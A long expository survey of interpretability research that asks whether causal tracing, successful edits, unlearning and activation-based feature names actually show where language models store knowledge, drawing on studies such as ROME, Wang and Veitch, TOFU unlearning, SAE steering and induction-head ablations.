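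Most of the variance must come from the last layer. The regression on layer had a root-mean-square error of 0.073 and explained 94.7% of the variance, so the total variance of the rewrite scores was about 0.073²/0.053, or 0.10. If eight layers average about 0.98, the ninth has to average close to zero to produce that much variance. ROME changes the MLP output at the subject's last token, and a later attention layer must carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. No layer follows layer 28, so an edit there cannot reach the output. The regression on layer mostly reflects this consequence of the architecture, which is not evidence of where facts are stored.

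ROME's high scores still count against the idea that an editor must find a fact before changing it, because edits succeeded at layers where causal tracing found little or no sign of the fact. But the scores don't show whether tracing would help when editing is difficult. Testing that would require edits that leave more variance unexplained, or stricter measures of success.

One-layer fine-tuning left more variance for tracing to explain. For error injection, the choice of layer explained about 76% of the variance, and tracing explained only 0.2 of the remaining 24 percentage points, less than 1% of them. The result is even clearer for tracing reversal, where layer explained only 6.7% of the variance and tracing added nothing.

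Hase and colleagues also scored the edits in other ways. The paraphrase score measures whether the new answer appears when the prompt has a different wording. The neighbourhood score measures whether predictions about similar subjects stay the same, and the overall score is the average of all three. For error injection, the percentages of variance explained were:

| Measure of success | Fine-tuning, 1 layer: layer alone | With tracing | ROME: layer alone | With tracing |
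|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 75.6 | 75.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Paraphrase | 6.1 | 6.3 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Overall | 64.2 | 64.3 | 62.0 | 62.9 |

For ROME's paraphrase score, layer leaves 72 percentage points of the variance unexplained, and tracing accounts for 2.4 of them. Across all editing problems and methods, the largest gain from adding tracing was 2.7 points for the paraphrase score and 2.0 for the neighbourhood score. Some of these small gains are statistically significant, but they don't necessarily mean that edits work better where the trace is strong. The regressions fit a separate slope for each layer, so a negative relationship improves the fit as much as a positive one. For ROME's overall score, the relationship with tracing was somewhat negative at most layers.

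These results answer the objection about ROME's near-perfect scores, because tracing predicted edit success poorly even where success varied a great deal. They also weaken the claim that layer choice is a far better predictor, since the neighbourhood score for error injection depends on neither tracing results nor layer choice. Someone choosing a layer to protect similar facts would have learned little from either.

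Unstable traces could also produce a weak correlation. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the Eiffel Tower's location with three differently worded prompts. The strongest layer was 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". This example covers only one fact, and the last prompt could just as well end in "France" or "the world", so the prompts may not all test the same thing. But if traces vary this much, measurement noise may explain some of the missing correlation in GPT-J. That would not make tracing more useful to someone editing the model, who has to work with the same noisy traces.

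Hase and colleagues note that they tested two models, of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts about relations between named things, and that larger models or other kinds of knowledge might behave differently.

### An intervention that answered a different question

Unlike a probe on h₂ in the toy network, causal tracing is an intervention, and the effects it measures are real. The mistake came later, when the answer to a question about activations stood in for the answer to a question about weights. In Pearl's notation, the two experiments estimate different quantities:

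- Tracing estimates p(Seattle | do(noise the subject), do(h = its clean value)).
- Editing estimates p(Paris | do(W = Ŵ)).

Fact forcing removes most of the differences between these expressions because both then use the same noise and target answer. With five-layer fine-tuning, the layers match as well. Tracing still explained only about three percentage points of the variance. The main remaining difference is that tracing replaces an activation during a single run, while editing changes the weights that the model uses for every prompt.

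Because of this difference, a layer can carry a fact in its output without storing it in its weights. An MLP's output is Wk, and k depends on what earlier layers have written. Suppose layer 3 recognises the Space Needle and writes a code for "landmark in Seattle", and layer 9 translates the code into a form that attention can copy to the end of the prompt. Restoring layer 9's clean output would bring "Seattle" back, so layer 9 would have a strong trace, but the association between the Space Needle and Seattle would be in layer 3's weights.

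Even if a layer stores a fact, it may not be the best place to edit that fact, because an edit may succeed by outweighing the old fact. Suppose three MLP layers each add to the score for "Seattle", and the model gives the answer with the highest score. If an edit replaces one layer's output with a score of 6 for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris" as long as the other two layers add less than 6 in total for "Seattle".

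| Edited layer | Its contribution to "Seattle" | Share of the score that restoring it recovers | "Seattle" after the edit | "Paris" after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 75% | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 25% | 3 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0% | 4 | 6 |

The trace correctly shows that layer A supplies most of the answer, yet the edit succeeds in all three layers, including C, which had nothing to do with the fact. ROME can also succeed in a layer that had nothing to do with the fact, because it searches for a value v\* that makes the new answer likely, and its formula works no matter what the layer produced before. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit like this can work by opening a pathway through an MLP layer that the model does not normally use. In that case, the edit's success would not confirm that the layer had stored the fact.

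Hase and colleagues similarly concluded that tracing shows where representations carry factual information during a run, while editing concerns where to intervene to make the model express something else. The two results are therefore compatible. They credited tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than elsewhere. To explain the successful edits at other layers, they suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do".

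They found their own suggestion puzzling because it implies that layers are fairly interchangeable, and they cited a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Meng and colleagues had cited the same study as evidence that swapping layers changes behaviour very little. Both could be right if swapping neighbouring layers does less damage than swapping distant ones.

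### How researchers choose layers now

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) separates the accuracy of tracing from its usefulness for editing. Park and Jo studied LLaDA and Dream, which generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In both models, tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, as in GPT. They checked this by zeroing MLP outputs, which tests necessity, and by using a gradient-based measure of each output's influence. The layer rankings agreed closely with tracing, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98.

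Park and Jo then moved a four-layer MEMIT edit along each model and measured how often it succeeded. In LLaDA, edit success and the tracing effect had a rank correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers and edit success followed a different pattern, although the other two methods had supported the tracing results there at least as strongly as in LLaDA. These are averages over facts, like those of Meng and colleagues, so the high correlation in LLaDA does not conflict with the GPT-J result. The Dream result shows that tracing effects and edit success can follow different patterns across layers even when averaged over facts. Park and Jo chose the layers for their remaining experiments by testing edits directly.

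Other researchers have responded to the GPT-J result in different ways. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) replaces tracing with a method that chooses layers using gradients calculated for both the old fact and the new one. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) notes that tracing, the computationally demanding step in the usual editing procedure, is hard to justify when its results don't correlate with edit success. *Moir* (2026), an editing method for six model versions, still selects the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect, and treats a sharp peak as a sign that the model stores facts locally and that edits will be precise.

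*Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the tracing experiments on Gemma-2-2B. Following the original convention, it chose layers 3 to 10 because freezing MLP outputs there reduced the tracing effect much more than freezing attention did. As a direct test, it also used MEMIT to edit the same 1,000 CounterFact facts in each of eight candidate bands of layers and compared the results.

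## Whether a successful edit shows where knowledge is stored

Meng and colleagues used a trace to decide where to edit. Researchers also reason from edits to locations. They change a component they suspect of producing a behaviour, and if the behaviour changes as expected, they conclude that it is located there. Hase and colleagues listed fourteen papers that check a localization this way. They pointed out that such an edit doesn't show that the component is necessary for the behaviour, or that it is the best one to change. Testing those claims requires editing other components with equal care.

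### Making Alpaca-7B more truthful

Wang and Veitch (2025) ran this test on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They first reproduced Inference-Time Intervention (Li et al., 2023), a steering method that trains a probe on each head to tell truthful from untruthful answers and selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method shifts each selected head's output along the mean difference between that head's outputs for truthful and untruthful answers. Wang and Veitch tested it on questions from TruthfulQA and scored the answers by multiplying their truthfulness by their informativeness, both rated by another language model.

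As a control, Wang and Veitch applied the same method to 16 random sets of 16 heads. The selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and pushing random heads often had no noticeable effect. This may not show that the selected heads are special, because the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the push. If a head's probe does badly, its mean difference may be mostly noise, and a better push at the same head might still work.

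Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location by training it. At each layer, the edit changes the residual stream as follows:

new stream = old stream + (a·o) Σ W_h b_h

Here o is the combined output of the layer's 32 heads, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream. The vectors a and b are learned. The number a·o sets the strength of the push for each input, and b_h sets the direction of the push at head h. To confine an edit to certain heads, they set b_h to zero for all the others. This is a version of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small addition to a weight matrix instead of the whole matrix. They trained the edits on 6,560 pairs of answers, using an objective that raises the truthful answer's probability relative to the untruthful one's by a set amount.

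Editing all the heads made the model far more truthful than Inference-Time Intervention had, with little loss of informativeness. Editing only the 16 selected heads worked about as well. But editing 16 random heads, the same ones that had seemed useless before, often worked just as well. The success with the selected heads is therefore weaker evidence than it would ordinarily be that truthfulness resides in them.

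Sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also trained edits on 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of these edits worked as well as editing all the heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the 24 are typical, about a fifth of the model's heads would work equally well. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 42%, or roughly 70 to 430 heads.

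Wang and Veitch restricted b but not a, so the strength of an edit at one head could still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in its layer. The experiment shows that an edit can write through many heads, but not that each of those heads contains information about truthfulness.

The heads with accurate probes did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for what the model "knows" but not for what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence rigorous.

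### How much evidence a success provides

If an edit at the right head always works and an edit at a wrong head works 21% of the time, as in the single-head experiment, then a success multiplies the odds that the researcher has found the right head by 1/0.21, or about 4.8. With 16 heads, random sets often succeed, so the factor is much closer to 1. ROME worked at nearly every layer of GPT-J, so its success at any one layer is almost no evidence of where the knowledge is stored.

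Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits alone provide "little to no evidence" of where a behaviour is encoded. A successful edit would be evidence if equally good edits elsewhere failed. For a fair comparison, the edits should have the same size, training data and measure of success, and researchers should tune each one separately. Wang and Veitch used a learning rate 20 times higher for single heads than for all heads together, because small edits benefited from a higher rate. With the same rate for both, editing single heads might have seemed ineffective.

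### Unlearning facts from known weights

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove private or dangerous information from a trained model. Localized unlearning updates only the weights that seem to store the information, in the hope of sparing everything else. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing weights this way helps. They made two language models forget a tenth of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

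The researchers restricted the updates to 10% of the models' value vectors, the vectors that MLP layers add to the residual stream in varying amounts. They chose these vectors using three existing methods. Activations picks the vectors that contribute most strongly while the model produces the answer to be forgotten, while MemFlex and WAGLE use gradients. For comparison, the researchers also chose 10% at random.

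| Vectors updated | LLaMA3.1-8B: trade-off | LLaMA3.1-8B: forgetting | OLMo2-7B: trade-off | OLMo2-7B: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Higher is better in every column. The trade-off score summarises how much a model retains as it forgets more. It is based on how much of an answer the model can complete after seeing the beginning. The forgetting score measures how well the model has forgotten the authors when its general performance has dropped to 95% of its original level. Random vectors did best in all four columns, although their lead over WAGLE in the first is within the noise.

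The three methods may have chosen the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues decided in advance where the knowledge would go. They trained a model on nine-tenths of TOFU, then taught it the remaining tenth while updating only a random 10% of its value vectors. Finally, they made it unlearn that tenth by updating either the same vectors or an equal number of others.

Knowing the right vectors made no clear difference. Across four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures, the right vectors had the better average in 9 of 16 comparisons, and the smallest p-value was 0.31. These p-values don't prove that the two sets are equally good, but the gaps were small. For example, with one common objective on LLaMA, the trade-off score was 0.619 for the right vectors and 0.625 for the others.

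One possible reason is that unlearning, like editing, can outweigh a fact without removing it. Training can change a different value vector so that it cancels the contribution of the vector that stores the fact. If later training disturbs the changed vector, the fact may come back. Lee and colleagues did not retrain the models afterwards, so their measures could not detect this.

### When the choice of location helped

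Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) retrained their models in *Mechanistic Unlearning* and found that location can matter. In three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they replaced facts about which sport an athlete plays. As in Meng and colleagues' account, MLP layers first add the sport to the activation at the athlete's name, and later components extract it. Guo and colleagues call the first step the fact-lookup stage.

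Guo and colleagues argued that causal tracing and similar methods, which measure only effects on the output, tend to pick out the extraction components. Editing those might leave the sport in the activations, where the model could still use it to answer another kind of question. They therefore edited the lookup layers and compared the results with edits to components chosen by causal tracing, to random components with the same number of parameters, and to the whole model.

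For groups of 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. To test whether the old facts remained, the researchers retrained each edited model on the true sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes on the early layers also still recovered the original sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by causal tracing.

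The retraining result comes from only one of their tasks. When they changed every athlete in a sport, relearning half of them made the rest easy to guess. On CounterFact, retraining recovered little, whichever components they had edited.

Guo and colleagues identified the lookup layers for sports facts by finding where probes' accuracy at naming the sport rose sharply. This signal is correlational, but they used it only to propose a location, then compared edits there with edits elsewhere. For CounterFact, they instead used interventions to find the components that directly affected the answer, and then the MLP layers that fed those components.

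Lee and colleagues compared two random sets of vectors spread over the same layers, while Guo and colleagues compared an early stage of recall with a later one. The choice of vectors within a stage may not matter much, even if the choice of stage does.

### Known storage and relearning together

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) combined a relearning test with data stored in known weights. They taught language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters the email addresses, phone numbers and other details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the changes from unlearning distinguished the weights that held the forgotten data from the rest.

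On email addresses in the smaller model, three existing methods scored between 0.500 and 0.515. One of them, SimNPO, updates the model without first locating the data, yet it reduced the share of each address that the model reproduced correctly to 17.7%, compared with 1.6% for a simple method given the correct locations. On phone numbers, the share was 1.7% with SimNPO and 6.3% with the simple method. A model can therefore stop producing information even when unlearning barely targets the weights that stored it.

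Boglioni and colleagues tested whether forgotten items would resurface by fine-tuning the models on other people's data and asking for each item 200 times. The method with the correct locations leaked the fewest email addresses, but it was no more resistant than SimNPO on phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. Its advantage on email addresses may come from its different training objective rather than from location. The study didn't run the same method on an equally large random set of weights, which would have been a fairer test.

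### Several meanings of "localized"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "localized", which can mean that a fact is readable from a few components, that changing the activity of a few components changes whether the model states the fact, or that changing a few weights is enough to rewrite it. A successful edit shows only that the fact is localized in the last sense, and doesn't show that other weights would have been worse to edit. Researchers have compared tracing with editing several times, but have rarely checked whether the components where a fact is easiest to read are also the best ones to edit. Measuring all three kinds of localization for the same facts in the same model remains an open problem.

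Lee and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues defined storage in yet another way, as the weights that changed when the model learned the fact. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, tested whether those weights are the best ones to update when removing the fact. They injected synthetic facts through known sets of parameters, and a scoring method identified the right set with an AUROC of 0.981. But the storage location matched the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, which is about chance. A LoRA update gave the better result for 35 of the 36.

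The best place to edit also depended on the training objective. Qian and colleagues selected the most promising weights separately for two closely related unlearning objectives, and the two sets shared only about a quarter of their weights.

A location found before training may also stop being the right one as the model trains. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models and repeatedly measured which connections mattered for a task. The important connections changed, even for tasks the models already did well, and they changed much more in attention layers than in MLP layers. Freezing everything outside the original location could therefore prevent a model from moving a task to better components. Chen and colleagues argue that localization has seemed to work mainly because researchers apply it to factual knowledge, which depends on the more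 stable MLP layers. That would fit Guo and colleagues' success with the lookup layers. But Lee and colleagues also edited facts in MLP layers and found no advantage in the right location, so stability alone can't explain when localization helps.

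## Neurons, features and attention heads named for what they accompany

Some researchers start with a single neuron, SAE feature or attention head and try to work out what it does, rather than starting with a fact and looking for the components responsible. They usually end up giving the component a name, such as "sentiment neuron" or "reasoning feature". The name implies a function, but researchers often choose it by looking at the text on which the component is active.

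### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time. After reading a text, the network holds 4,096 numbers, one per unit, or neuron. They trained linear classifiers on these numbers to tell positive reviews from negative ones and noticed that most of the predictive power came from one unit. On film reviews from the IMDB website, a threshold on this unit classified 92.30% correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. They took the small gap to suggest that this unit contained almost all the information the network had retained about sentiment.

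The gap shows only that the other units add little once the sentiment neuron is known. They might still hold the same information. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by retraining the classifier without the neuron as an input.

| Data | All units | All except the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (film review sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
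| Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered performance by more than 0.7 points. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Stanford data, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most beat the classifier that used only the sentiment neuron. Using 100 units is a large advantage over using one, but the result shows that many other units carry information about sentiment.

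The name may also be too broad. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every Stanford test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was still 89.13% accurate. The network's final state therefore depends heavily on how a text ends. They tested all the units together, but Radford and colleagues had described the neuron as tracking the local sentiment of a review as the network reads it.

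None of this contradicts the strongest evidence in the 2017 paper, which came from an intervention. Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at 1 or −1 while the network wrote new reviews, and the reviews came out positive or negative to match, so the network's writing depends on the neuron. Some negative reviews still contained positive sentences, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. Donnelly and Roegiest changed only the inputs of a separate classifier and left the language model unchanged, so their results concern where sentiment can be decoded. To find out whether the network needs the neuron, a researcher would have to hold it at a neutral value and check whether the network could still keep a review's tone consistent.

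Later work on transformers looked for a direction instead of a neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models. Intervening on this direction changed the models' behaviour on both toy tasks and the Stanford data.

### Naming neurons automatically

A large model has far too many neurons for people to study one by one. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The procedure, which researchers now also apply to SAE features, has three steps:

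1. Run the model on a large collection of text and pick out the passages that activate the neuron most.
2. Show these passages to another language model and ask it to describe what they have in common.
3. Ask a language model to predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The scoring procedure doesn't change any activations, so the score can't show whether the neuron affects the output. In the toy network, h₂ has no effect on the answer, but suppose a researcher describes it as "active when the network answers +". Activations predicted from this description would have a correlation of 0.8 with the actual ones. Bills and colleagues considered a description with about that score to account for most of a neuron's strongest activations.

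The name also depends on which texts the researcher searches. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey, describes a neuron that researchers had identified with horse racing. When they tested the neuron on new contexts they had written, they found that it responded to racing in general.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons by observation and by intervention. The observational test covered a sample of 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. They wrote sentences containing words that fit each description and searched a large corpus for other words that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the words its description covered, and the description covered 50% of the words that activated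 the neuron. One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The scores were high partly because the test of GPT-4's predictions was easy. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Unless "2001" appears in one of the random passages, the mistake goes unnoticed and the description can get a perfect score.

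Huang and colleagues intervened on prompts such as "The year after 2023 is" by replacing a neuron's activation with the value it had on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carried the year, the model should answer 2001. They did this for groups of neurons whose descriptions mentioned numbers, verbs, times or places, on tasks such as converting units and naming capitals. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's score, at random, or by how closely the neuron's activation followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

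On most tasks, neurons chosen by GPT-4's score had no more effect than random ones, though they did somewhat better on numbers. Neurons chosen by their activations on the test prompts had a much larger effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% by this measure accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Correlation was therefore a useful guide to which neurons mattered when the researchers measured it directly on the task. GPT-4 lost much of this information when it condensed a neuron's activations into a phrase.

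Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect. This is weak evidence against any particular neuron having a role, because each MLP layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons and several may carry the same information.

### Describing what a feature promotes

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual way of describing a feature, from the text that activates it most strongly, with two methods meant to describe its effects. Vocabulary projection multiplies the feature's direction by the model's output matrix, as the logit lens does with an activation, and lists the words whose scores rise or fall most. Token change amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 random passages and lists the words whose scores change most. In both methods, a language model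 then turns the words into a description. Only token change is an intervention. Vocabulary projection doesn't run the model, so it misses any effect the feature has through later layers.

They tested each description on both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For inputs, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group activated it more on average. For outputs, they amplified the feature while the model being studied wrote text, and did the same with two random features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

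The usual descriptions did better on the input test and the new ones did better on the output test, often by 15 to 30 points, for both SAE features and MLP neurons in four models. Combining all three sources usually gave the best results on both tests. One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it promoted words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

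They also manually compared the activation-based and vocabulary-projection descriptions of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features, covered different aspects of one concept for 23, and had no clear connection for 13. For the other 23, the projection gave a broader version of the concept.

Researchers call a feature "dead" if no text in their collection activates it, but other text may still do so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 dead features and wrote prompts using the words that each feature promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features.

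The output test has a weakness too, because it forces the feature to a high value and so measures the feature's effects when amplified, which may differ from its effects at ordinary strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also note that the test is noisy and that their methods can't easily describe features with no natural expression in words, such as a token's position in the text.

### Features that respond and features that produce

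Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text, from output features, which make the model more likely to write particular words. To measure both roles, they first listed the 20 words that vocabulary projection associates most strongly with a feature.

The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that appear in this list. The output score comes from an intervention. The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplified the feature. They then found the highest-ranked listed word in the model's predictions and computed

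P = (1 − r/V) · p

Here r is the word's rank among all possible next words, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it.

They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma-2 models. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, this pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both. Similarly, Billa found that steering had little effect in layers where probes could already classify the concept easily.

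One feature in layer 8 was active on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Mild amplification had no effect, and strong amplification made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its token list consisted of forms of "hair". Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Someone who named this feature after the words that activated it would not have expected this effect.

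Arad and colleagues checked whether the output score identifies good features for steering. Without selection, 20 words of steered text contained on average about 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random groups of the same size made no significant difference. Even among features from late layers, the score separated good ones from bad ones. The result isn't surprising, since the output score is itself a small steering test, but computing the score takes only one run of the model and no labelled examples.

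They also tried AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods on which SAE features had done badly. Its score combines ratings of how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instructions.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, repeated without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
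| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the originally reported figures. Relative to their own repeat of the experiment, selecting features multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The score with selection also seems to leave out concepts whose features fail the threshold, whereas the scores for other methods cover every concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored about twice as high as using the selected features.

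*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through steering experiments. Across several tasks and steering methods, choosing the features whose activations correlated best with a behaviour did not give the best steering.

### Features for reasoning, or for words like "wait"

Names for abstract abilities are harder to check than names such as "hair". Several research groups have looked for features that encode reasoning by comparing a model's activations on step-by-step solutions with those on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions also use certain words often, such as "wait", "but" and "let". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the features they found this way tracked the reasoning or the words.

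The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect SAE features to capture words. An SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation, with a penalty for every feature it uses. Suppose a typical word such as "wait" adds a component of length 1 along a single direction, and everything else about the reasoning also has length 1 but is spread randomly over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. In the paper's simplified model, the penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets the smaller ones to zero. If that amount is 0.2, the SAE keeps 0.8 of the word's component, or 64% of its squared length, but only about 1% of the squared length of everything else. It therefore loses nearly all of the part that varies from one solution to another, which may be the part that matters for reasoning.

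Ma and colleagues ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text divided by their standard deviation. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating words into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. This counts effects as small as d = 0.2 and uses the insertion method that worked best for each feature. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, an average of 44% of the features showed a large effect, with d of at least 0.8.

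For the features that didn't respond to inserted words, the language model Gemini 3 Pro tried to construct counterexamples by writing non-reasoning text that activated them and by paraphrasing solutions to keep the reasoning without activating them. It succeeded in some form for all 248 features tested, and none of them met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

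The criteria are strict, and the language model had up to ten attempts at each feature. Perhaps few features of any kind would pass such a search. It would help to know how often the same procedure rejects features whose meaning nobody disputes. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features and accept that reasoning could be spread over many features.

Most of these experiments change the text the model reads and then observe the feature, so they show what activates a feature but not what it does. The paper includes one small steering test, which amplified three features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but two of these drops are large. The drops don't show that the features take part in reasoning, because a push of twice a feature's maximum activation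 could disrupt a model whatever its direction. Amplifying random features by the same amount would have shown how much of the damage was specific to these three.

### Heads that form as an ability improves

Researchers can also name a component for something that happens while it forms during training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again, an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely. An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each token, which token came before it.

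Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use what it has read earlier in a text. They measured it as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th, so a higher number means the model gains more from the extra context. Across 34 models, this difference rose suddenly from below 0.15 to about 0.4, typically after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with only one layer can't form induction heads, and their in-context learning barely improved.

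Olsson and colleagues also intervened, changing the architecture so that an attention head could form an induction head without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then learned to use context, and larger models did so earlier in training. They also disabled heads one at a time in small models, and found that in those with only attention layers, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads.

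They had no such ablations for their largest models, and said so. In a table, they grade the evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models, "medium, causal" for small models with MLPs, and "medium, correlational" for large ones. They also named a possible confounder. When the ability appears, a model may be learning to combine its layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. In that case, in-context learning could improve alongside induction heads without depending mainly on them.

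Others repeated the claim with less care about which kind of evidence supported it. The 2024 survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes induction heads as "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two occur together, though it also cites experiments that manipulated the heads.

### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a summary of the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If the prompt pairs words with their opposites, for example, the summary should lead the model to give the opposite of the next word.

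They identified induction heads by their attention weights on repeated random text, and function-vector heads by an intervention. They averaged a head's output over prompts that demonstrated a task, then inserted this average into prompts with shuffled answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. The more the insertion raised the probability of the right answer, the higher the head's score.

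The top 2% of heads for induction and the top 2% for function vectors hardly overlapped. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and shared 5% to 15% in the others. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Disabling induction heads could therefore do harm only because some of them were also good function-vector heads.

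To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the heads with the highest induction scores but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the function-vector heads lowered it considerably. This gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds mattered about equally.

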